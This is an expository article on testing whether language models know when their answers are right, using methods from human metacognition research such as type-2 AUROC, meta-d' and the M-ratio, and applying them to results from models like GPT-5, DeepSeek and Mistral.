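# Testing whether AI systems know what they know, with methods from human and animal metacognition research

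## What it means to know what one knows, and how it is measured

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A student uses it when she skips an exam question because nothing comes to mind, or goes back to an answer that felt wrong. Psychologists have studied this ability in people for more than a century, mostly by asking them how confident they are in each answer and checking whether the confident answers are right. Confidence and accuracy are usually linked, though imperfectly. In recent years researchers have given the same kinds of test to artificial neural networks, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models produce text one word fragment (a "token") at a time, and they write fluently whether or not they are right. With a good measure of their confidence, a reader would know which answers to check.

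It is fairly easy to find a link between a model's confidence and its accuracy, but much harder to interpret it. A model may have low confidence in its answer to a question about a minor medieval treaty only because such questions are hard for everybody. The central question in this research is therefore whether a model's confidence tracks whether its own answers are correct, or only reflects cues in the question that any observer could read.

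### Monitoring and control

The vocabulary comes from research on memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides cognition into two levels. The object-level carries out mental tasks, such as learning a word list or searching for a name. The meta-level holds a model of those tasks, but the object-level has no model of the meta-level. In monitoring, information flows from the object-level to the meta-level and updates the model. In control, information flows the other way and starts, continues or stops a process.

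Control can only be as good as the monitoring it relies on. Nelson and Leonesio told college students to study each item for as long as they needed to be sure of 100% recall, but the students later recalled only 49% of the items.

Nelson and Narens also don't assume that people report accurately on their own minds. They treat introspection as behaviour that needs explaining, much as a specialist in optics studies a telescope to find out where it is accurate and where it distorts. The same approach suits a language model. When a model outputs "I am 90% sure", that sentence is itself output, and only measurement can show whether it carries any information about the answer's accuracy.

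Writers on language models often use "metacognition" more loosely. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) finds no agreed definition; in many papers the word means only that a model rereads and revises its output. Tests in the psychological tradition use a narrower definition, which requires two responses to the same item. The subject performs a type-1 task, such as answering a question or classifying an image, and then makes a type-2 judgement about whether that response is correct. The judgement can also come first, as a prediction.

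### Sensitivity, bias, calibration and efficiency

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 90 right. Model A gives every answer 90% confidence, while Model B gives its right answers 95% and its wrong answers 60%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right | 90% | 95% |
| Confidence when wrong | 90% | 60% |
| Mean confidence | 90% | 91.5% |
| Average gap between confidence and share correct | 0 points | 10.5 points |
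| Type-2 AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the share of answers that are correct. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but Model B is not, because all the answers it rates 95% likely to be correct are right and all those it rates 60% likely are wrong.

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a subject's right answers from its errors. A common measure, the type-2 AUROC, is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. Every comparison is a tie for model A, so it scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Someone who can check only ten answers would catch all ten of model B's errors by checking the ones marked 60%, while checking ten of model A's answers would catch one error on average.

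Model A needs only its average score to achieve perfect calibration. Poor calibration is also the easier fault to repair. Anyone with a record of model B's past results can relabel its 95% as 100% and its 60% as 0%, but no relabelling helps with model A. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) made a repair of this sort to a system they had trained to predict whether other models' answers were right. They used a held-out 5% of the data to adjust its confidence scale. For one target model, Gemma3-27B, the calibration error fell from 0.029 to 0.016, while the AUROC stayed at 0.865.

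Metacognitive bias is the tendency to report high or low confidence regardless of accuracy. If model B lowered every rating by 30 points, it would report 65% and 30%, and its AUROC would still be 1. Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that several popular statistics, including the plain correlation between confidence and accuracy, mix bias with sensitivity, so a subject who simply reports low confidence can appear to have low sensitivity.

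Sensitivity also rises with performance, so the same person appears more sensitive on an easy task than on a hard one. At the extreme, a person who guesses throughout a two-choice task is right half the time, and nothing distinguishes the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. Metacognitive efficiency corrects for this. Fleming and Lau estimate how well an ideal observer would have to perform the type-1 task to produce the subject's confidence ratings, and divide that by how well the subject actually performed. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available for the answer was lost in the confidence rating. Without such a correction, a stronger language model could appear better at judging its own answers merely because more of them are correct.

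### What can serve as a model's confidence

With people, confidence is usually whatever they report. A language model offers at least five candidates, and they need not agree.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of confidence. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, so on a multiple-choice question the experimenter can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D. Open-ended answers are harder to measure because the same correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the probability of a particular sentence depends on its wording as well as its content. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses token probabilities as its confidence measure and acknowledges that they partly measure fluency. The P(True) method, which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids the wording problem. The experimenter shows the model its own answer,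 asks whether it is true, and compares the probabilities of "true" and "false".

Stated confidence is the word or number a model gives when asked how sure it is. Researchers can collect it even when the developer hides the token probabilities, which is the case for most deployed models according to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026). But the numbers are coarse. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six main models and found that the three most frequent values on a 0–100 scale made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of responses. As a result, many right answers get the same confidence score as wrong ones.

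A third measure is agreement among repeated samples. The experimenter asks the same question several times, for example ten, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and calculates the share of samples that give the most common answer. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that this resembles the psychologist Asher Koriat's theory of human confidence, in which certainty arises from the consistency of the candidate answers that come to mind. The measure fails when errors are stable, because a model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it in every sample.

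The experimenter can also let the model decline to answer and treat declining as low confidence. Tests of animals rely on similar behaviour because an animal cannot give a percentage. Rats, for example, wait longer for a food reward after decisions in which they appear more confident. Whether the subject declines gives only one bit of information per question, and it depends on the criterion, the level of confidence at which the subject switches from answering to declining. Instructions, payoffs and training can change a model's criterion without changing its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

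Finally, researchers can examine the network's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, fed questions to a model, recorded the activations in every fifth layer at the last token of the question, and trained a probe (a simple classifier) to predict from them whether the model's answer would be right. A successful probe shows that an experimenter with labelled examples can extract this information, but not whether the model itself uses it.

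Given how differently these measures come about, some disagreement among them is unsurprising, but it can be large. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites results by Cacioli in which probes reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same items where stated confidence was near chance. The paper attributes the gap to a failure of readout: the network contains a signal, and the process that generates the number does not transmit it faithfully. That may be right, but a probe can also score well by picking up how hard the question is. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared probes, stated confidence and sampling agreement across 30 experimental conditions, and for factual recall a baseline with access to the prompt alone largely matched the probes. (Sampling agreement came out as the most informative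 measure, with roughly twice the resolution of stated confidence at about ten times the computing cost.)

Researchers also haven't settled how a model arrives at the confidence it states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* describes two possibilities, which neuroscientists have long debated for human confidence. The stated number might be a readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer, or it might come from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. If the evaluation is separate, the stated number and the token probabilities could differ even if nothing has gone wrong.

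No ranking of the measures has held up across studies. Steyvers and Peters conclude that token probabilities usually give better sensitivity than stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated and another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions. It also shows that which one does better can depend on the details of the comparison, even when the answers are identical. Liu and colleagues quote efficiency ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 from work with token probabilities and about 0.62 to 0.92 from work with stated confidence, though the models and tasks also differed. A finding that a model does or does not know what it knows is therefore specific to the measure used and how it was obtained.

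### Three explanations for a link between confidence and correctness

Suppose that some measure does separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. At least three things could be going on:

- The model reads surface cues. The topic, the length of the question, its format or the fame of the person in it suggests how hard the question is, for anyone.
- The model has learned its own track record. It tends to do well on chemistry and badly on local history, and its confidence follows the category.
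- The model detects a signal specific to this question, for instance whether its search for this particular fact succeeded.

For example, a model might be asked for the birth years of two equally obscure nineteenth-century botanists when it has learned only one of the dates. The questions also match in topic, length and format, so a model that relied on surface cues or its track record would be equally confident in both answers. Only a question-specific signal could make its confidence differ.

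On standard test sets, a predictor of whether a model will answer correctly can often score well without drawing on the model's self-knowledge. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) describe several ways this happens in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. A guesser has at least a 50% chance on a question with two options and almost none on an open-ended one, so a predictor can score well on a mixed set by detecting the format. Accuracy also varies by subject area, so a predictor can score well by learning only which areas the model tends to get right. Some sets cannot test self-knowledge at all, because their labels don't depend on what the model knows. For example, one popular collection counts "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable for every model.

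An outside observer can use surface cues without knowing anything about the model, and can use the track record after seeing enough of the model's past results. Evidence for privileged access, meaning information about a model's correctness that the model has and an outsider lacks, therefore has to come from the question-specific signal. Even for that signal, an outsider may have a good substitute in another model. Ashuach and colleagues compared three models of similar size and found that any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Where one model fails to retrieve a fact, another probably fails too, so the second model's internal state is a fair guide to the first's. If a test finds no advantage for the model itself, the model may still have a private signal that this shared difficulty hides.

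In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) require second-order computation as well as privileged access, meaning that the report must come from a representation that is about the model's other representations. They point out that every output of a network depends on its internal states, yet nobody thinks a model is introspecting when it classifies the sentiment of a film review. Second-order computation is a reasonable condition for introspection in the strong sense, but accuracy scores alone cannot establish it. Behavioural tests can do much to answer the narrower question of whether a model's confidence follows its own correctness, provided they rule out surface cues and track record as explanations.

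### Judgements before and after the answer

How much a test can rule out depends partly on when the judgement is made. Nelson and Narens distinguish retrospective judgements, about a response already given, from prospective ones, about a future response. They divide prospective judgements into three kinds: predictions of how easy something will be to learn, predictions of whether one will still recall an item that one can recall now, and the feeling of knowing, the sense that one knows something one cannot currently recall. In people, these three correlate only weakly, so skill at one is poor evidence of skill at another.

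With a language model, the distinction depends on what the experimenter shows it. Xiao and colleagues used both versions. In the retrospective version, the judging model saw a question and an answer and judged, yes or no, whether the answer was correct. In the prospective version, it saw only the question and the name of the model that would answer. Seo and colleagues argue that the prospective version is the cleaner test of self-knowledge, because a judge that can see the answer may simply mark it as a teacher would, which requires only knowledge of the subject. Xiao and colleagues' results fit that argument. With answers visible, Qwen2.5-72B was better than the weaker Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct. With answers hidden, the two models were about equally good at it. However, the prospective version also excludes any evidence that arises while the model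 works on the answer, such as a calculation that fails.

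## How confidence ratings are scored with type-2 analysis and meta-d'

An efficiency score compares a subject's confidence ratings with those of an ideal observer who performs the same task equally well. Researchers predict that observer's ratings using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence. Psychologists have used the theory for about seventy years to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from their preference for one answer.

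### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a pattern flashes on a screen and an observer says whether it tilted left or right. The theory assumes that each flash produces a single number in the observer, called the evidence, and that higher values favour "right". The senses are noisy, so the same pattern produces a different number each time. Over many flashes, the left-tilted patterns give a normal distribution of evidence, and the right-tilted patterns give another with a higher mean. In the standard version of the theory, both have a standard deviation of 1. The observer answers "right" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off called the criterion.

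The experimenter sees only the answers, but two proportions are enough to locate the distributions. The hit rate (HR) is the share of right-tilted patterns that the observer calls "right". The false-alarm rate (FAR) is the share of left-tilted patterns that the observer also calls "right". Let z convert a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.841) is 1. Then:

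d' = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

Here d' is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, and c is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between them.

With a hit rate of 84.1% and a false-alarm rate of 15.9%, the z values are 1 and −1, so d' is 2 and c is 0. If the same person grew reluctant to say "right" and moved the criterion up by half a standard deviation, the hit rate would fall to 69.1% and the false-alarm rate to 6.7%. The share of correct answers would drop from 84% to 81%, but d' would still be 2.

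### From decisions to confidence

Suppose the person also rates their confidence in each answer as high or low. Type-2 analysis sorts the trials by whether the answer was correct, while type-1 analysis sorts them by which pattern appeared. Fleming and Lau call the share of correct answers given with high confidence the type-2 hit rate, and the share of errors given with high confidence the type-2 false-alarm rate.

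An ideal observer bases confidence on the same evidence as the answer. Answers are more likely to be correct when the evidence is far from the criterion, so the observer reports high confidence when the distance in either direction is large enough. For example, if d' = 2 and c = 0, the two means are −1 and +1, and the observer might report high confidence for evidence below −1 or above +1. Out of 100,000 right-tilted patterns, 84,134 produce evidence above 0 and therefore correct answers, and 50,000 produce evidence above +1. The observer therefore reports high confidence for 59.4% of correct answers. Out of 100,000 left-tilted patterns, 15,866 produce evidence above 0 and therefore errors, and 2,275 produce evidence above +1, so the observer reports high confidence for 14.3% of errors. The same figures hold for "left" answers by symmetry.

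More generally, write Φ for the share of a standard normal curve below a given point. With c = 0 and confidence cut-offs at −k and +k, the two rates are:

type-2 hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − k) / Φ(d'/2)

type-2 false-alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − k) / Φ(−d'/2)

A less cautious observer with k = 0.5 would give high confidence to 82.2% of correct answers and 42.1% of errors. A very cautious one with k = 2 would give high confidence to only 18.9% of correct answers and 0.9% of errors. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every value of k gives the type-2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under it is the type-2 AUROC. A rating scale with several levels gives several points on this curve. For example, the experimenter can divide a four-point scale into low and high confidence between 1 and 2, between 2 and 3, or between 3 and 4, and each division gives one point.

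Applying the d' formula directly to the type-2 rates, instead of using the curve, gives a result that depends on the observer's willingness to report high confidence. For the ideal observer above, changing only that willingness gives 1.12 with k = 0.5, 1.30 with k = 1 and 1.50 with k = 2. The formula assumes normal distributions, but the evidence on correct trials is not normally distributed because it includes only the part of a normal distribution on one side of the criterion. Fleming and Lau reject this "type-2 d'" for that reason and recommend the area under the curve, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

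A practical weakness of the area is that it shrinks when the confidence scale is coarse. The ideal observer with d' = 2 reaches an area of 0.80 if it can report confidence in fine steps, but only 0.73 if it can report only "high" or "low", with cut-offs at ±1. A subject who uses only a few values on a long scale loses area in the same way.

### Why the area rises with performance

The type-2 AUROC is free of bias in the use of the confidence scale but, as *The future of metacognition research* notes, still sensitive to performance on the task. The formulas above give the size of the effect for ideal observers, all of whom use every bit of their evidence when they rate their confidence:

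| d' | Share of answers correct | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Metacognition is perfect in every row, but the area under the type-2 ROC curve is smaller on harder tasks because a larger share of the answers are guesses (Guggenmos, 2021, *Measuring metacognitive performance*). The position of the type-1 criterion also affects the area.

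A type-2 AUROC of 0.80 could therefore come from an ideal observer with d' = 2, or from a subject with d' = 3 who lost much information between answer and rating. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) found a case where the AUROC was higher for one combination of language model and task, while the efficiency ratio was higher for another.

### Meta-d' and the M-ratio

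Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau found a way to use this dependence in 2012. For an ideal observer, d' and the criterion completely determine the type-2 ROC. The calculation can therefore run backwards, from an observed type-2 ROC to the d' of the ideal observer who would have produced it. That value is meta-d'. The steps are:

1. Calculate d' and c from the answers alone, ignoring confidence.
2. Calculate the type-2 hit and false-alarm rates for each split of the confidence scale.
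3. Work out the type-2 ROC that an ideal observer would produce at each possible value of d', keeping the criterion in the same relative position (c/d') as in the real data.
4. Take the value of d' whose curve best matches the observed rates. This is meta-d'.
5. Divide meta-d' by d' to get the M-ratio.

A second system also has d' = 2 and c = 0. It reports high confidence for 59.4% of its correct answers, like the ideal observer, but also for 35.7% of its errors. An ideal observer with d' = 1 can produce the same two percentages. Its means lie at −0.5 and +0.5, and it reports high confidence beyond cut-offs at about ±0.725. Out of 100,000 right-tilted patterns, it gets about 69,150 right, 41,090 of them (59.4%) with high confidence. Out of 100,000 left-tilted patterns, it gets about 30,850 wrong, 11,025 of them (35.7%) with high confidence. The second system's confidence ratings therefore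 separate its correct answers from its errors only as well as those of an ideal observer with d' = 1, so its meta-d' is 1 and its M-ratio (meta-d' divided by d') is 0.5.

One pair of rates was enough here because, as Fleming and Lau note, the ideal curves for different values of d' do not overlap. Meta-d' and d' are also in the same units, so one can be divided by the other. An area under a curve and a percentage of correct answers cannot be compared in this way.

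A low M-ratio shows the size of a loss but not its cause. In *HMeta-d*, Fleming (2017) simulated an observer with d' = 2 and added random noise only to the evidence used for the confidence rating. The answers still gave d' = 2, but the M-ratio dropped to about 0.64. Confidence cut-offs that drift from trial to trial would cause a similar drop even if the evidence were intact, and Fleming and Lau point out that meta-d' cannot distinguish between these two faults.

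### Fitting meta-d' to data

Real data contain several confidence levels and sampling noise, so no ideal observer matches them exactly. The analysis starts with a count of trials for each combination of stimulus, response and rating. The counts below come from an example in Fleming's tutorial, with the two categories renamed "left" and "right" and confidence rated from 1 to 3.

| Pattern shown | "left", 3 | "left", 2 | "left", 1 | "right", 1 | "right", 2 | "right", 3 |
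|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Right | 3 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 27 | 89 |

The column totals give the type-1 results. The observer called 128 of the 146 right-tilted patterns "right", and 16 of the 186 left-tilted ones, so d' is about 2.5. The model for the ratings has five unknowns: meta-d' and two confidence cut-offs on each side of the criterion. For any set of values, it predicts the probability of each rating, given the pattern and the answer. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the values that make the observed counts most probable, while keeping the cut-offs in order.

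This works well with plenty of data but poorly with little. The table has only one highly confident "right" response to a left-tilted pattern, and with fewer trials it might have none. Researchers usually handle empty cells by adding a small number to every cell (Fleming added 0.25 in simulations), which can distort the estimate. They also usually compute one estimate per subject and then compare groups as if those estimates were exact.

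Fleming's alternative is a hierarchical Bayesian model. It assumes that the logarithms of subjects' M-ratios come from a common distribution, and it estimates that distribution and the individual values together. Subjects with little data then have less influence on the group result, and empty cells need no correction. Fleming tested the methods on simulated groups of 20 subjects with known M-ratios. With fewer than about 200 trials per subject, the older methods produced too many false positives, in which the group's M-ratio appeared to differ from its true value. The hierarchical method kept false positives under control down to about 50 trials. For a single subject, its main benefit is that it gives a range of plausible values instead of a point estimate, but maximum likelihood may be simpler.

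### Dependence on performance and bias

The M-ratio only partly removes the influence of performance, although that was its purpose. Guggenmos examined the Confidence Database, a shared collection of human confidence data that then held 145 datasets from 6,912 people. Because d' is the M-ratio's denominator, random error in d' also affects the M-ratio, which alone could create a false correlation between the two. Guggenmos therefore split each person's trials into halves and calculated d' from one half and the M-ratio from the other. The M-ratio still fell slightly as d' rose, with a regression coefficient of −0.08 and a standard error of 0.03. In simulations, the M-ratio also dropped towards zero as performance approached chance, unless the ratings were either nearly perfect or entirely random.

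Some researchers prefer to subtract d' from meta-d' instead of dividing, because a ratio becomes unstable when d' is small. The difference depended on d' more strongly than the ratio did, with a coefficient of −0.17, and Guggenmos advises against using it to measure efficiency. The logarithm of the M-ratio showed no clear linear trend with d', though a weak rank correlation remained when Guggenmos pooled the participants. The hierarchical estimates also depended on d' more strongly than the plain ratio did, with a coefficient of −0.19.

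*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) makes a larger comparison, covering 17 measures on six large data sets. To check that each measure responds to what it is supposed to measure, Rahnev first altered a small share of the confidence ratings, lowering them by a point after correct answers and raising them by a point after errors. In the largest set, with 3,000 trials per person, meta-d' fell from 1.14 to 0.98, 0.84 and 0.72 as the altered share rose to 2%, 4% and 6%. All 17 measures fell, so they all pick up real information about correctness. But many depended strongly on task performance. They depended only weakly on bias, whether towards one answer or towards one end of the confidence scale.

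The evidence on the M-ratio is mixed. Rahnev cites an earlier experiment by Shekhar and Rahnev in which the M-ratio did not depend on performance but did vary in a complicated way with a person's general level of confidence. Servajean and Servajean report that Rahnev still considers it a good default after comparing the alternatives. That seems reasonable, since the remaining dependence on performance that Guggenmos found is small. Because of that dependence, though, a small difference in M-ratio between two subjects with very different d' is weak evidence of a difference in metacognition.

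M-ratio estimates are also noisy, especially when there are few trials or accuracy is low. Among participants in the Confidence Database with at least 400 trials and a d' above 0.5, Guggenmos found negative M-ratios in 2.4% and values above 1.5 in 4%. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, the figures were 4% and 10%. The correlation between M-ratios from two halves of a person's data was 0.6 at best with fewer than 400 trials in each half, and reached about 0.85 with 600 to 800. In simulations with 400 to 600 trials, the correlation was about 0.8 when subjects got 80% of answers right and about 0.4 when they got 60% right. Rahnev found high agreement between halves of the same data but poor agreement between separate tests for most measures. Trials are limited in experiments with people, but researchers can usually run thousands on a language model.

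### Unequal variances and M-ratios above 1

The calculation of meta-d' normally assumes that both evidence distributions have the same spread. A researcher can check this by plotting z(HR) against z(FAR) at several cut-offs. If both distributions are normal, the points form a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the "left" evidence divided by that of the "right" evidence, so a slope of 1 means equal spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) gives a typical slope of about 0.80 for human recognition memory, where the two categories are new and old items. When the slope s differs from 1, d' changes with the criterion, and researchers can replace it with d_a, which is the line's intercept multiplied by √(2/(1 + s²)). When s = 1, d_a equals d'.

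Correcting meta-d' for unequal spread is harder. Maniscalco and Lau's software lets the user set the ratio of the two spreads, but a change in that ratio can look the same as a difference in efficiency between "left" and "right" answers. Fleming therefore recommends assuming equal spread unless independent estimates are available. Servajean and Servajean note that assuming equal spread is easier to defend when subjects choose between two stimuli shown together than when they classify one.

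An M-ratio can exceed 1 when a person's confidence draws on information that the model's ideal observer lacks. That observer makes the best possible use of the evidence that produced the answer, but has no other evidence. A person may keep processing the stimulus after answering, or may know that their attention lapsed on that trial. Fleming lists such additional information as a cause of ratios above 1. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* suggests that they arise because answer and confidence come from partly parallel streams of processing. *Overlapping yet dissociable contributions of superiority illusion features to Ponzo illusion strength* uses the term "superefficiency" and says that it is not well understood.

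Confidence can also follow a subject's correctness simply because some items are easier than others. Type-2 analysis assumes that all items are about equally difficult, in which case, as Fleming and Lau explain, any variation in accuracy and confidence must come from noise inside the observer. Guggenmos warns that mixing easy and hard items inflates estimates of metacognitive ability, because subjects can give high confidence to the easy items and low confidence to the hard ones.

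The inflation can be large. Suppose half the items in a two-choice test are easy and half are hard, and a system gets 95% of the easy items and 55% of the hard ones right, with no preference for either answer. It reports high confidence on every easy item and low confidence on every hard one, and has no other information about which of its answers are wrong. It therefore reports high confidence on 63.3% of its correct answers and 10% of its errors, which gives a type-2 AUROC of 0.77. Its overall accuracy of 75% corresponds to a d' of 1.35, but its meta-d' is about 2.45, so its M-ratio is 1.8.

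Anyone who could tell the easy items from the hard ones could have given the same ratings. Most question sets for language models vary widely in difficulty, so even a high M-ratio does not show that a model has any private information about its answers. Holding difficulty constant would remove the problem, but this is much easier with the tilt of a pattern than with questions of fact.

### Questions without two possible answers

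Fitting meta-d' also requires a task with two classes of stimulus, two possible responses and a confidence rating, as in the table of tilted patterns. Questions like "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" don't divide into two classes, and the answer could be any name. After asking a thousand such questions, an experimenter has a list of answers marked correct or incorrect, each with a level of confidence.

Some researchers apply meta-d' anyway by relabelling the data. They replace the two stimulus classes with "correct" and "incorrect", and the ratings with levels of confidence. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* argues that this makes the M-ratio meaningless. The fit still needs a two-way response, which the model never gave, so these researchers split the confidence scale in the middle and treat confidence above the split as the response "correct" and confidence below it as "incorrect". With this split,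 d' measures how far confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d' measures the same separation again, using the finer levels of confidence on either side of the split.

When d' and meta-d' both come from a single table of correctness by confidence, their ratio, the M-ratio, can't distinguish good confidence ratings from bad ones. Suppose the confidence distributions for right and wrong answers are normal and equally wide. A model whose distributions are only 0.2 standard deviations apart has a d' and a meta-d' of 0.2, while a model whose distributions are 3 standard deviations apart has a d' and a meta-d' of 3. Both have an M-ratio of 1, although the first model's confidence is almost useless and the second's is excellent. In an ordinary two-choice task, d' comes from the answers and meta-d' from the ratings, so the ratio can reveal a loss between them.

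Any remaining difference from 1 reflects the shape of the distributions. The first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* itself used relabelled data and reported M-ratios. The current version withdraws them because they ranked the models almost exactly as the slopes of the models' z-transformed curves did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, which meant that the M-ratios had been tracking unequal variance. Published M-ratios close to 1, such as those Liu and colleagues quote for token probabilities, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the questions offered two choices.

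Servajean and Servajean are more permissive. They write that researchers can in practice extend meta-d' to open-ended questions by relabelling answers as correct or incorrect, though some of its assumptions may then fail. They also say researchers should prefer meta-d' wherever it is applicable. They do not explain how the ratio would avoid the problem of the shared table, and in their own experiments they avoid it by using two-choice tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing.

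An experimenter could also relabel the data by converting the share of correct answers into d' as though each question had offered two options, and then fitting meta-d' to the ratings. The ratio meta-d'/d' would no longer always be 1, but its denominator would be wrong. A model that got 43% of open questions right would have a d' of about −0.35, which means worse than guessing, even though a guesser would get almost none of those questions right. For tasks that do not fit the two-choice format, Fleming suggests the type-2 AUROC. Another option is to change the questions, for example by giving the model two candidate answers to choose from. This makes d' valid again, but it tests recognition of the answer instead of recall.

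### Metacognitive information

Peter Dayan proposed a different kind of measure in *Metacognitive Information Theory* (2023). It rests on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. If a subject is right half the time, then whether a given answer is right is as uncertain as a coin toss, and the entropy of correctness, H(correct), is 1 bit. At 84.1% correct it is 0.63 bits. Learning the subject's confidence usually reduces this uncertainty, and the average reduction is the mutual information between correctness and confidence, I(correct; confidence). Dayan defined several ways to normalise this quantity. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* uses the following one:

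metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

The result is 0 if confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 if it reveals correctness with certainty. For the ideal observer with d' = 2 and cut-offs at ±1, confidence removes 0.085 of the 0.63 bits of uncertainty about correctness, or 13%. For the system with the same d' and an M-ratio of 0.5, it removes 0.022 bits, or 3.5%.

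The measure doesn't require normal distributions or a two-way decision, so it applies to two-choice, multiple-choice and open questions. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* applies measures from the same family to human confidence ratings in a face-matching task. In a finite sample, even random confidence ratings appear to carry a little information, so the measure needs a correction. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* shuffles the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times, recalculates the measure each time, and subtracts the level that arises by chance.

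Dividing by H(correct) adjusts this ratio for how often the subject is right, but does not compare the subject with an ideal observer. Despite its name, the ratio therefore does not measure efficiency in the sense that the M-ratio does. In the worked example, the ideal observers with d' = 1 and d' = 2 both use all of their evidence, but the first scores 3.9% and the second 13%. A low score may mean poor monitoring or a hard task, as with the type-2 AUROC. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* the two measures ranked the models identically. For open questions, researchers can measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but without a type-1 d' they have no established way to measure how much better it could have separated them.

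## Confidence ratings from language models

Fitting meta-d' requires a two-choice task, so confidence ratings are easiest to interpret when the model had only two possible answers. Studies that use open-ended questions are more common, but their results have been harder to establish, and the main finding of one of the largest has changed twice.

### Two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean gave three tasks to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, all released in 2025. The first was to decide whether a sentence or phrase was positive or negative, and the second was to decide whether a sentence came from speech or writing. For the third, the experimenters deleted one "the" from about half the sentences, and the model decided whether a "the" was missing. Each sentence was presented in a new conversation, with a single prompt that asked for both the answer and a confidence rating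 from 1 to 5. Each model completed 20,000 trials of the sentiment task, where errors were rare, and 10,000 of each of the others.

| Task | Model | d' | M-ratio | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
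| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing "the" | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Every M-ratio is clearly between 0 and 1, so the ratings carried information about correctness, but less than the answers would have allowed. GPT-5's ratios varied the least, from 0.83 to 0.87. They were higher than DeepSeek's by 0.16 in the sentiment task and by 0.21 in the speech-or-writing task. However, GPT-5 reasoned before answering and DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off, so the two models were not tested under the same conditions. The differences in the missing-"the" task are uncertain. Even with 10,000 trials, the 95% interval for Mistral's ratio in that task runs from 0.58 to 0.81.

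GPT-5's M-ratio hardly changed between tasks, but its AUROC fell from 0.87 on the sentiment task to 0.73 on the speech-or-writing task. Across the nine conditions, the AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d'. Someone who looked only at the AUROC might conclude that GPT-5 monitors its judgements better on the sentiment task, when it is mainly better at the task itself.

M-ratio and AUROC can rank conditions in opposite orders. DeepSeek in the sentiment task has a lower M-ratio than Mistral in the speech-or-writing task (0.69 against 0.77) but a higher AUROC (0.80 against 0.67). Servajean and Servajean link the reversal to Mistral's lower d'. An ideal observer with DeepSeek's d' of 3.24 and a fine confidence scale would reach an AUROC of about 0.92, and one with Mistral's d' of 2.30 would reach about 0.83.

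The difference in d' probably isn't the whole explanation, because Mistral also fell further short of its ideal AUROC than DeepSeek did. The models used the full confidence scale in the sentiment task, but in the other tasks Mistral used essentially only two of the five points, which lowers its AUROC. Meta-d' compares a model with an ideal observer whose ratings are equally coarse, so using fewer points does not lower a model's meta-d'.

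The M-ratio is better for measuring how much of the available evidence reaches the rating, but someone deciding which answers to check needs the AUROC. In the missing-"the" task, Mistral had a fairly high M-ratio of 0.69, but its AUROC of 0.55 means that its ratings were barely better than a coin toss at telling right answers from wrong ones. A system can also use metacognitive sensitivity to choose between models. In *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*, Trinh, Pham and colleagues used meta-d' to help a program learn which of several models to trust on a task, and the combination was more accurate than the individual models.

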